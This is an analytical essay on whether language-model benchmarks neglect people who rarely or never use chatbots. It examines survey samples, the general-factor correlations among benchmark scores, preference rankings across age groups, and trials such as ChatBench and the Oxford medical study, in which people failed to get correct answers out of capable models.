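Of the survey's 136 non-adopters, 98 used chatbots every few months and only 38 never used them. If half of those 38 choose a task, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, which is too wide to show whether non-users differ from occasional users. It is also unclear who counted as an adopter. The main text includes people who use chatbots a few times a week, but the appendix describes only daily users. Both definitions leave out people who use chatbots a few times a month, so the differences the survey found are between frequent users and people who rarely or never use chatbots.

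Only 18 of the 230 respondents were 65 or over, and adopters and non-adopters had similar ages, unlike users and non-users in the Pew survey. Respondents were also well educated, with 58% holding at least a four-year degree. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the people with the least exposure to chatbots, such as those who are rarely online, could not have taken part in either the survey or the video interviews.

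Even in this sample, women were 30% less likely than men to be adopters, and people in rural areas were 40% less likely than people in cities. People with a professional degree or a doctorate were nearly three times as likely to be adopters as people without a two-year degree. The researchers randomly turned away some adopters to balance the groups, so these figures don't describe the country as a whole.

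Zhou and colleagues use these differences to argue that neglecting non-adopters is unfair to groups that technology has often served badly. The differences also complicate the comparison of tasks, because the z-tests compare raw percentages. The caregiving result may reflect the larger share of women among non-adopters and have little to do with chatbot use. If so, benchmark builders could find many of the missing questions by sampling more conversations from women who already use chatbots.

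### Giving non-adopters more weight

Researchers often hire people on sites like Prolific to write questions, label data and choose between answers. In September 2025, Zhou and colleagues surveyed 500 of these workers, without selecting for age, gender or ethnicity, and found that under 5% had never used a chatbot. The paper contrasts this with the 66% of Americans who had never used ChatGPT as of June 2025, but this exaggerates the gap because many people use a different chatbot. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* (2025), half of Americans were already using a language model in January 2025. A fairer comparison is about 5% with about 50%, which still makes non-users about a tenth as common on Prolific as in the country as a whole.

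This skews the data only if non-adopters would label it differently. Zhou and colleagues cite research showing that labels vary with other characteristics of the people who provide them, but they did not compare adopters' and non-adopters' labels. The two groups might differ on long answers. Zhou and colleagues observe that these can be an obstacle for people who speak English as a second language, while a rater who reads quickly might prefer the extra detail.

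They propose giving non-adopters' labels more weight, and point to jury learning, a method by Gordon and colleagues in which researchers decide how much influence each group of annotators has, much as a court might decide the make-up of a jury. If 50 of 1,000 annotators have never used a chatbot, researchers could give them half of the total influence by counting each of their labels 19 times (50 × 19 = 950, the number of other annotators).

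The cost is a loss of precision, because the result now depends heavily on 50 people. A standard formula for the effective sample size, where w is each person's weight, gives

(Σw)² / Σw² = (950 + 950)² / (950 + 50 × 19²) = 190

The weighted average is about as precise as one from 190 equally weighted annotators, although the researchers have hired 1,000. The weighting also magnifies any peculiarities of the 50, who may well be unusual because they do online tasks for a living but avoid chatbots.

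Recruiting more non-users would be better, but if 5% of Prolific workers are non-users, researchers would have to screen about 10,000 workers to find 500. The screening questions in Zhou and colleagues' check took about a minute, so a large developer could afford to screen that many.

Weighting helps less with interaction logs because they contain no questions from people who never use chatbots. Zhou and colleagues recommend giving more weight to the questions of occasional users. For people who never use chatbots, they recommend interviews and participatory design, in which potential users help plan a product. They also warn that careless projects of this kind can exploit the people they consult.

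### New questions and a new kind of task

Zhou and colleagues also want to change what benchmarks contain. Their simplest proposal, re-grounding, is to rewrite a benchmark question so that it reflects a real need of a particular group. For example, a question might ask a chatbot to explain new jargon in familiar terms, or to explain the pension rules for retired teachers. Existing research can provide a starting point. They cite a project that uses chatbots to help clinicians with prior authorisation, the approval an insurer gives before a medical procedure, and propose extending it to help patients understand what their policies cover.

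Tests of technology use could change in the same way. They could include filing taxes with free software, booking a medical appointment or uploading coursework, as well as programming and online shopping. A tester can check fairly easily whether the appointment exists or the file has arrived. These tasks would fit into an ordinary benchmark more easily than the other proposals.

The most ambitious proposal is a task called sensemaking. In the example, a person has surgery in a week and must change their daily routines until then to limit discomfort and the risk of injury. The model receives a profile of the person, details of the situation and a request for what they should know. It might outline a plan, bring together what the person has told it, look up relevant information and work out how to teach it. This could take several turns, in which the model acts as a tutor and adapts to the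 person's questions.

Besides factual accuracy, the evaluation could assess whether the person felt in control, understood the subject better and learned strategies for similar problems. The researchers want to test, for example, whether a person can get support through a new diagnosis instead of whether the model can name the stages of cancer.

This outline is not yet a benchmark because it lacks a fixed set of cases and a scoring rule. The measures also require human participants, so rerunning the task for each new model would be expensive. Feelings of control and understanding can mislead, because someone may come away confident in wrong advice. Testing what the person knows before and after the conversation would be more reliable.

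Anyone facing surgery might ask the same thing, including people who use chatbots every day, so the example is a better argument for testing long, personal problems than for recruiting a particular group of people. Because it measures what the person gets out of the exchange, a poor result could come from the model's knowledge or from how the person and the model communicated.

### No model answered the questions

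Zhou and colleagues did not test a model on non-adopters' questions, so their evidence can show that benchmarks leave out such questions, but not that models answer them poorly.

Even the coverage gap rests on the researchers' reading of the literature, not on a count. They searched the ACL's collection of papers for work that might meet the needs their interviewees described, then judged which needs existing tasks missed and which they fitted badly. They deliberately left out more applied fields to see what language researchers attend to when they first develop models. The search may therefore have missed tests built by researchers in medicine, law or finance.

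The study did include recordings of ChatGPT attempting everyday tasks, which interviewers showed at the end. The script's prompts include summarising a document about applying for a visa, drawing up a summer budget, finding a time when three people can meet and listing what to know before renovating a kitchen for under $10,000. Interviewers introduced these as tasks they had seen language models "aptly complete", and afterwards warned that a chatbot can also invent information, such as titles of nonexistent books. The researchers chose successful examples, so the recordings cannot show how often ChatGPT would get such requests right, only that an everyday request can be unlike the usual benchmark tasks and still be easy for a model.

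## The case that existing evaluation already captures the ability

A sceptic could accept that benchmarks leave out non-adopters' questions and still see no need to test models on them. Nobody seems to have made this argument directly against Zhou and colleagues; it is an inference from research on how benchmark scores relate to one another.

1. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which suggests that a single underlying ability produces most of the differences between them.
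2. Everyday questions call for the same ability, but less of it. A model that can solve research problems in mathematics can also explain what "escrow" means.
3. Leading models would therefore get nearly all everyday questions right.
4. If every leading model scores close to 100%, the new questions leave the order of models unchanged.

Developers may also see such questions without looking for them, because current users already ask chatbots about insurance and visas, and chatbot use is spreading to new groups.

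### How much one factor explains

Researchers look for a single underlying ability with methods that psychologists developed for intelligence tests. They put the scores in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. The share of the grid's total variation that this sum captures is called the "variance explained", and it measures how well one number can stand in for the full set of scores. Factor analysis is similar but tries to separate what the benchmarks have in common from what is specific to each.

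If every pair among k benchmarks had the same correlation r (zero or above), the first component would explain a share of

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined scores on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard in July 2026. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance. That share would be about 8% (1/12) if the benchmarks were unrelated, and 81% if every pair correlated at 0.79.

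Other collections of models give similar results. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) was among the first papers to report a general factor. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) examined base models, which lack the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) aimed to shorten six popular benchmarks without losing information. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Burnham, 2025) used data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Two papers from 2026, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, report similar analyses.

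| Source | Models | Benchmarks | Variance one factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 language-model tests | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8, on knowledge, common sense, maths, programming, truthfulness and languages | Nearly 80% |
| Kipnis and colleagues | More than 5,000 | 6, on knowledge, science, maths, common sense, pronouns and truthfulness | 79.3% |
| Burnham | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
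| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 widely used benchmarks | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5, on knowledge, science, maths and programming | 90% |
| Zhu | 96, counting different settings of one model separately | 12, including 4 on professional work or tool use | 79.4% |

The methods differ, so small differences between these percentages mean little. Even the lowest is at the top of the range for people, whose general factor of intelligence typically explains 40 to 50% of the variance, according to Ilić and Gignac. The pattern also appears in Danish. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), one component explained 75% of the variance across eight tests, and the test with questions from Danish citizenship exams correlated most strongly with that component.

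Sceptics can also point to a more practical result from Kipnis and colleagues, who cut 28,632 questions to 858 and could still reconstruct a model's average score with a typical error of about 0.6 percentage points. Most of the questions were redundant, and thousands more of the same kinds would have been too.

### Does the factor extend to untested questions?

These correlations describe the benchmarks that researchers put in the grid, and many of those are similar. Five of the six in *metabench* are multiple choice. One factor would probably explain most of the variation in scores on similar tests, even if models differed in abilities those tests don't measure. Ilić and Gignac suggest that the similarity of their own tests may have inflated the factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* likewise attributes its 75% partly to the limitations of current benchmarks, many of which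 measure the same thing.

The 90% in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* could depend heavily on which benchmarks were selected. It comes from five benchmarks, including HumanEval, a programming test, but not MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. The correlation between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro was only 0.04. This is weak evidence that the abilities they test are unrelated, because some pairs of benchmarks in the analysis had as few as five models in common. But a factor computed without MMLU-Pro can't show that those abilities are related either.

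Specific differences can also remain after researchers account for a general factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that, at a given level of general ability, models that did better on HellaSwag tended to do worse on TruthfulQA. In HellaSwag, models choose the most plausible continuation of a story, while TruthfulQA tests whether they avoid false answers. This pattern could matter for everyday questions about health and money, which often have a plausible wrong answer.

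Zhu's study is the best evidence that the factor reaches beyond exam questions. Four of its 12 benchmarks test paid professional work or multi-step tool use, and they did not form a separate factor under a rule Zhu set in advance. Zhu also hid each of the four in turn and predicted models' scores on it from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the 11 accounted for 77% of the differences between models. Three factors accounted for 81%, so a single average misses a little. That advantage disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, but those methods fitted the data less well.

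However, when Zhu hid one test of professional work, the other three were still among the predictors. Hiding all four at once would have been closer to the case of non-adopters' questions, which may not closely resemble any benchmark in the grid. Zhu did not try this, and notes that a benchmark needs outside evidence if it measures something the existing set does not represent.

Scores also rise together because models improve over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything, so a grid that contains both will show high correlations even if recent models have different strengths. Epoch AI, which reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, gives this warning about its own figures. Zhu tried to remove the effect by subtracting the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. The first factor's share of the variance shared by the benchmarks then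 fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 rows in the grid, the true fall could be anything from zero to more than 30 percentage points. The adjusted figure is still more relevant to someone choosing among models released in the same few months.

The sceptic also needs to explain why one factor appears in benchmark scores. Burnham describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all.

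If the deep explanation is right, a model that gets better at mathematics also gets better at explaining pension rules, whether or not anybody asks about pensions. If the contingent explanation is right, scores rise together because developers work on whatever their customers ask for and their testers measure. Non-adopters could then have needs that developers haven't worked on, as Zhou and colleagues suspect.

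Burnham finds a little evidence for the contingent world in the second component of the data, which he calls "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it because they were strong at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. This matches Anthropic's focus on programming and suggests that progress in one area does not automatically carry over to others. The component was only borderline significant, and Burnham does not consider it strong evidence.

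Burnham proposes testing whether scores follow the general factor on an unusual benchmark whose questions have not leaked into training data. Non-adopters' questions might suit such a test, but he points out that outsiders don't know what models saw in training. A pension question that is rare in benchmarks may be common on the web, in which case a good result would be little evidence of how models handle unfamiliar questions in general.

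### Easy questions and the ceiling

The claim that everyday questions would leave the order of models unchanged has a mathematical form in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. The index puts every model on a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and chose the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The predicted score is

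score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Far above that point, large differences in capability produce almost no difference in score.

On the paper's scale, which differs from the published index, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. On an invented hard benchmark with a slope of 3 and a difficulty of 2.2, GPT-4o would score 22% and GPT-5 79%. On an invented easy one with the same slope and a difficulty of 0, they would score 99.5% and 99.96%. Out of 1,000 easy questions, GPT-4o would miss about five and GPT-5 probably none. A few errors in the answer key could outweigh that difference, so the easy benchmark would be almost useless for ranking the two models.

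The calculation depends on assuming that everyday questions have a difficulty of 0. The ECI cannot provide this number for a benchmark that nobody has run, because Ho and colleagues estimate a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores on it. A model's capability alone therefore does not predict its score on new questions.

Factor analysis has the same limitation. Rescaling each benchmark's scores to an average of 0 discards how hard each benchmark is. Suppose three models score 80%, 85% and 90% on exam questions, and 55%, 60% and 65% on questions about personal circumstances. The scores correlate perfectly, one factor explains all the variance, and the models rank in the same order on both tests, but every model scores 25 points lower on the personal questions. A common factor is therefore much stronger evidence that the order of the models would stay the same than that they would all score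 near 100%.

The remaining argument is the intuition that any system capable of research mathematics must find everyday questions easy. This is convincing for questions about what a household term means, but less so for whether an insurance policy covers a particular leak. That answer may depend on a clause in the policy and on facts the person has not mentioned, which mathematical ability cannot supply.

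Even where the single scale has plenty of data, it predicts scores imperfectly. Ho and colleagues' predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number is a simplification, and that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning and often lack realism.

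The way Epoch AI picks benchmarks may add to the problem. It generally looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and unsaturated, which makes sense for an index meant to compare models. But it would be unlikely to choose a test of everyday questions on which every model scored 99%, although a hesitant pensioner could learn from that test whether chatbots are reliable enough to use.

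### A few costly mistakes

A score close to 100% may not show that a model is reliable, because an average counts every mistake equally. In a hypothetical benchmark with 950 questions about the meaning of terms and 50 about deadlines for insurance claims, a wrong definition costs the person $1 in wasted time and a wrong deadline costs $2,000 in lost benefits.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
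| Correct on terms | 96% | 98% |
| Correct on deadlines | 100% | 90% |
| **Overall score** | **96.2%** | **97.6%** |
| Cost of 38 wrong definitions (A) or 19 (B) | $38 | $19 |
| Cost of 0 wrong deadlines (A) or 5 (B) | $0 | $10,000 |

Model B has the higher score, but its mistakes do far more harm. Publishing accuracy by type of question would reveal this problem if the benchmark includes enough questions about deadlines.

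The number of questions needed can be large. If a model makes no mistakes on n questions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Model A's perfect result on 50 deadlines is therefore compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. Showing that a model gets fewer than one deadline in 1,000 wrong would take about 3,000 questions without a mistake. A general benchmark with only a handful of such questions cannot show this, however strongly its scores correlate with those on other benchmarks.

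### Different people prefer different models

Some rankings depend on people's votes rather than on accuracy, and their order of models can change depending on who votes. The largest study of this is HUMAINE, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. All three work for Prolific, which also supplied the participants.

The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and compared 28 models. To make smaller groups large enough to analyse, they filled 22 categories, each combining country with age, ethnicity or political affiliation. The age bands were 18 to 34, 35 to 54, and 55 and over. Each category produced between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, and one person could take part in several categories.

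Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three messages, they picked a winner or declared a tie on five measures: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and which model was better overall. The typical session took 15 minutes. A language model classified 71.5% of the conversations as finding information and 10.5% as requests for personal advice. Both are much closer to what non-adopters need than a programming test is.

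Petrova and colleagues turned the votes into ratings with a statistical model that allows for ties. The probability that a participant prefers model A to model B is

e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

where ν sets how common ties are, and η is A's advantage over B for that participant. The advantage combines the difference in the two models' general ratings with adjustments for the person's age, ethnicity and politics. Because the formula estimates these adjustments together, it can separate the influence of being over 55 from that of being, say, a Republican. The researchers then weighted the results to match census figures.

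Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The order of the others depended on who was voting. Petrova and colleagues compared each model's rank within a group to its overall rank and averaged the differences. The average shift was 2.8 places across age groups, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for political affiliation. Among Americans, Mistral's Magistral Medium came first with people under 35 but fifth with those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it came second and tenth with the same age groups.

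Two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by an average of 9.3 places. A shift of 2.8 places is about 30% of that, so age groups still agree more than they disagree. Some of the movement may be noise, since many of the lower-ranked models had ratings too close to tell apart, and a tiny change in votes could move them several places.

These shifts show that people of different ages prefer different models, but not that any model gives older people less accurate answers. Nobody checked the replies against a correct answer, and a participant who asks about an unfamiliar illness may be unable to judge whether the reply is right. Two models could give the same correct advice, one in a brisk list and the other in friendly paragraphs, and younger and older voters could prefer different models because of the style. Participants also chose their own topics, so the age groups may have been judging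 answers to different questions.

An earlier pilot with 514 people suggests that such votes are hard to interpret as judgements of accuracy. Participants rated models on 30 qualities, but their ratings for effectiveness and reasoning were so closely correlated that the researchers could not separate them statistically. Preference and benchmark performance can also differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the clear favourite in HUMAINE, ranked 13th on HELM, a collection of automated benchmarks.

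Differences in accuracy could still explain some of the shifts. If older participants asked more about medicines, and Magistral Medium made more mistakes about medicines, that might lower its rank among them. Petrova and colleagues have released their data, so researchers could check this by having experts mark a sample of the answers given to each age group.

HUMAINE also didn't compare adopters with non-adopters. Age is only a rough substitute, because many people over 55 use chatbots and many younger people don't. All participants came from Prolific, where Zhou and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of workers had never used a chatbot. HUMAINE's older participants are therefore probably more at ease with chatbots than most people their age, so the study may understate the differences in the wider population.

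A later paper, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026), shows that a pooled ranking can poorly serve groups whose preferences differ from the majority's. Khalaf and colleagues divided HUMAINE's voters by ethnicity and the Arena website's voters by the language of their prompts. They then looked for the best mix of models, where each user is given one model from the mix at random, with set probabilities. On Arena, the mix that did best against every rival across all voters consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The mix chosen for the best result in the worst-served language group contained four models. In both datasets, choosing the mix this second way raised the win rate for the worst-served group and slightly lowered it for the best-served. Khalaf and colleagues did not divide HUMAINE's voters by age, where Petrova and colleagues had found the largest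 disagreement.

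## The case that the weakness lies in the conversation

On this third view, models often have the knowledge that people need, but people fail to obtain it. A model can have accurate information about which leaks an insurer pays for, yet someone with a dripping ceiling may not think to mention that the pipe had been leaking for months. Or the model may list several possibilities and the person may settle on the wrong one. Models would then score well on non-adopters' questions, as the sceptic expects, even though non-adopters themselves came away with wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues accept part of this view, since they want evaluations to measure what people can do with a model, but the view also suggests that collecting new questions would achieve little by itself.

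Researchers can test this view by giving a model the full text of a question and then seeing what happens when a person has to ask the question.

### Exam questions with a person asking

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, did this with 396 questions from MMLU, a benchmark built largely from exams. They recruited Americans through Prolific and paid them $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer. Participants answered some questions alone and others with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model. The dataset contains 7,336 conversations, including those from two pilot studies.

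To measure each model alone, the researchers gave it the question with its answer options 50 times and let it reply freely. The results below come from the main study of 650 people. The last column covers participants who could use the chatbot without first attempting the question themselves.

| Model | Subject | Model alone | Person alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Elementary maths | 99% | 78% | 92% |
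| GPT-4o | High school maths | 85% | 41% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | College maths | 73% | 28% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | Physics | 97% | 55% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | Moral scenarios | 72% | 73% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | Elementary maths | 88% | 81% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | High school maths | 64% | 45% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | College maths | 41% | 40% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | Physics | 62% | 46% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | Moral scenarios | 49% | 79% | 72% |

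GPT-4o helped people in maths and physics, but they still did 7 to 21 points worse than the model did alone. People using Llama did roughly as well as Llama alone in maths and physics, and much better than it on moral scenarios. So GPT-4o's average lead over Llama shrank from about 25 points to 9 when people used the models. Anyone choosing between the two by their benchmark scores would have overestimated how much the choice mattered to users.

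The model's accuracy on a question also poorly predicted how well people answered it with the model's help. The correlation was 0.45, whereas a perfect match would have given about 0.9 after allowing for chance variation in people's answers.

To find out why, Chang and colleagues used another copy of GPT-4o to classify the conversations. Only 34% went the way a benchmark assumes, with the person typing the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer. They then looked at more than 300 conversations in which people got a question wrong with GPT-4o's help, even though the model always got it right alone. The model had given the correct answer in 36% of these, so the person must have ignored or misread it. It gave no clear answer in another 43% and a wrong one in 21%. Often the person had asked a related but different question and left out something the problem needed.

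The study may exaggerate this loss, because the website stopped participants from copying and pasting the question. Chang and colleagues wanted to imitate someone who already has a question in mind, but few people have a four-option algebra problem in mind, and retyping one for ten cents encourages shortcuts. Outside the study, someone puzzled by an insurer's letter could paste in the whole letter. For questions about personal circumstances, the study may understate the loss, because participants had every relevant fact on the screen.

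Some of the mismatch between benchmark scores and people's results comes from the answer format rather than the people. Many leaderboards make a model answer with a single letter and no working. GPT-4o scored 49% on high school maths under that rule and 85% without it. Across both models and all five subjects, single-letter scores differed from people's results by an average of 21 points, and free-reply scores by 10. Testers could remove about half of the mismatch by letting models answer normally.

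### Medical advice that did not get through

Medicine is closer to what non-adopters might ask about. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports an Oxford-led trial with 1,298 British adults, run on Prolific in autumn 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios about an everyday illness, which included irrelevant details. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

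The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group, the control group, used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

| Named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
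| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a chatbot. That works out to the control group naming one in at most 48% of its responses.

On average, the success rate fell from 95% to 69% when a participant described the problem, and then to under 34.5% when the participant drew a conclusion from the conversation. The second drop was larger, at least 34 points compared with about 26.

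Missing details help explain the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned further symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the reply could be. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

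The second loss arose because participants could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models proposed an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. The scoring may overstate this loss, because participants were asked which conditions lay behind their decision and might have left out a condition they had understood.

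Choosing what to do matters more to a patient than naming the illness, but the evidence for the third view is weaker on that choice. People with a chatbot chose correctly in under 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. But the models alone chose correctly in only 56.3%, even with all the facts. The conversation lowered accuracy by at least 12 points, while the models' own mistakes accounted for 44. An ordinary benchmark with questions about what a patient should do would have revealed most of this weakness without any participants.

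The usual medical benchmark would not have revealed this weakness. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions, taken from medical licensing exams, about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, but that comparison is based on only ten scenarios, one of which had just six matching exam questions.

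### Newer models and experienced users

All these models date from 2024, and far better ones have replaced them. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but did not know whether the people using them would benefit. A newer model might ask for missing symptoms more often, or it might just give a longer list of possibilities.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial using the leading models of 2026. The closest study is a Chinese trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which compared AI assistance with ordinary internet search. It enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to be public.

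Trials with medically trained people are more encouraging. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with a language model picked the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, though doctors working with AI did not clearly beat AI alone. Failure in conversation is therefore not inevitable, and knowing the subject probably helps people describe a case and judge the reply.

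These trials do not show whether experience with chatbots helps. Of the 68 medical students, 65 had used language models before. Chang and colleagues did not report participants' earlier chatbot use. Bean and colleagues asked about it and tested in supplementary tables whether it affected the results, but their article does not report accuracy separately for beginners. They may have had few complete beginners to analyse. A year later, Zhou and colleagues found that at most 5% of people on Prolific had never used a chatbot. At 5%, Bean and colleagues would have had 65 beginners, or about 16 in each group. Even twice as many would be too few for a useful comparison.

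Inexperienced people could do worse at the first step. They may not have learned that a chatbot needs details, or that they can question its answer, and some social groups phrase their requests differently. The second step may depend less on experience, since using a chatbot every day to write emails does not teach someone to choose between two diagnoses. Frequent users might even do worse there if they have come to trust the answers too much. The Oxford results are therefore a reason to test non-adopters, but they do not show how non-adopters would do.

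### The model in the test and the chatbot on the website

Benchmark scores can also mislead even when questions are worded well. Testers usually send questions to a model through an API, an interface that connects their software directly to it. Most people use a website or an app, where the company adds hidden instructions and other software around the model.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface. They used nine benchmarks, six of them in Kipnis and colleagues' shortened 858-question form. They entered every prompt in a new chat with personalisation switched off, and repeated each test five times between March and May 2026.

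All seven systems scored lower on the website than through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points and by 3.4 on average. Their answers on the website also varied more from one attempt to the next. The systems' rankings on the website only partly matched their rankings through the API, with an average rank correlation of 0.52. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API (92.4% to 87.3%) but slightly lower on the website (88.3% to 89.0%).

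Rankings were least stable where the systems were nearly equal. The rank correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, where all scores fell between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test with scores from about 12% to 63%. A website is therefore unlikely to turn a weak model into a strong one, but small leads on a leaderboard may make no difference to people who use the product.

Wang and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. When they added publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions to the API, its answers became about as variable as the website's, but the difference in accuracy remained almost unchanged. The companies may also run slightly different models on the website and the API, which outsiders cannot check.

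The figure of 3.4 points may not apply to a beginner either. The researchers used paid accounts, while someone trying a chatbot for the first time would probably use a free one. They also switched off web search, or told the chatbot not to use it, although search could help with a question about this year's pension rules. In any case, the difference is small compared with the one in the Oxford trial, where participants scored 60 points lower than the models. Benchmark builders can also deal with the smaller difference fairly easily by sending their questions through the website.

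### Putting vague questions into a benchmark

Defenders of question sets can reply that a benchmark can include untidy messages, such as ones that leave out a symptom, use the wrong word or assume something false. Testers can give credit for asking about the missing fact and deduct it for guessing. They can also run thousands of such messages at little cost and reuse them for every new model.

Researchers have started to build tests of this kind in medicine. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) criticises benchmarks for starting with an already organised case, and checks whether a model first asks the key questions and corrects a patient's unsafe plan. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tests advice on how urgently a patient needs care. When a patient describes a symptom too vaguely, the best reply may be a few well-chosen questions and a brief safety warning. If the patient then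 reports weakness on one side of the body, the model should send them to emergency care. If they report only that they skipped a meal and soon felt better, simple advice may be enough.

Such tests can also address part of the second loss in the Oxford trial, since a grader can identify a confusing reply without observing a user. *CARE-Bench* treats a reply as a problem if it mixes self-care advice, emergency warnings and further questions, because the patient cannot tell which to act on.

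The way a case is presented can noticeably affect scores. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested models on 17 medical scenarios, both in a structured form and in the style of a patient's message. Five models averaged 63.6% in one format and 70.1% in the other. However, the versions sometimes differed in information as well as tone. For a dangerous complication of diabetes, the structured version included a full set of laboratory results, while the patient-style versions included only a reading from a home meter.

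Language models wrote those scenarios under a doctor's direction, which suggests a difficulty with the reply. An expert or model imitating a confused patient has to guess which details the patient would leave out. Collecting opening messages from people who have the problem would be safer, but messages from adopters may not represent non-adopters. Vague wording therefore strengthens the case for involving non-adopters, even if they turn out to ask about ordinary topics.

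A fixed set of messages also cannot test much of a conversation, because the person's second message depends on the model's first reply. Testers cannot replay an old conversation with a new model once the replies differ. They also need actual readers to find out whether people understand a reply, even if it looks clear to a grader.

Tests with people may be less expensive than their critics suppose. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298, which a large AI company could easily afford. That total excludes the platform's fees and the doctors' time. Time is a bigger obstacle, since collecting the responses took nearly eight weeks and companies now release new models every few weeks.

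### Simulated users

A faster option is to have a second language model play the person. The tester gives this model a problem and a role, and it exchanges messages with the chatbot until it reaches an answer. Unlike a fixed question set, the model can respond to the chatbot's replies.

Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o as the patient in all ten scenarios. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with under 34.5% for real participants, and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, compared with about 43%. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. How often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how often real people did.

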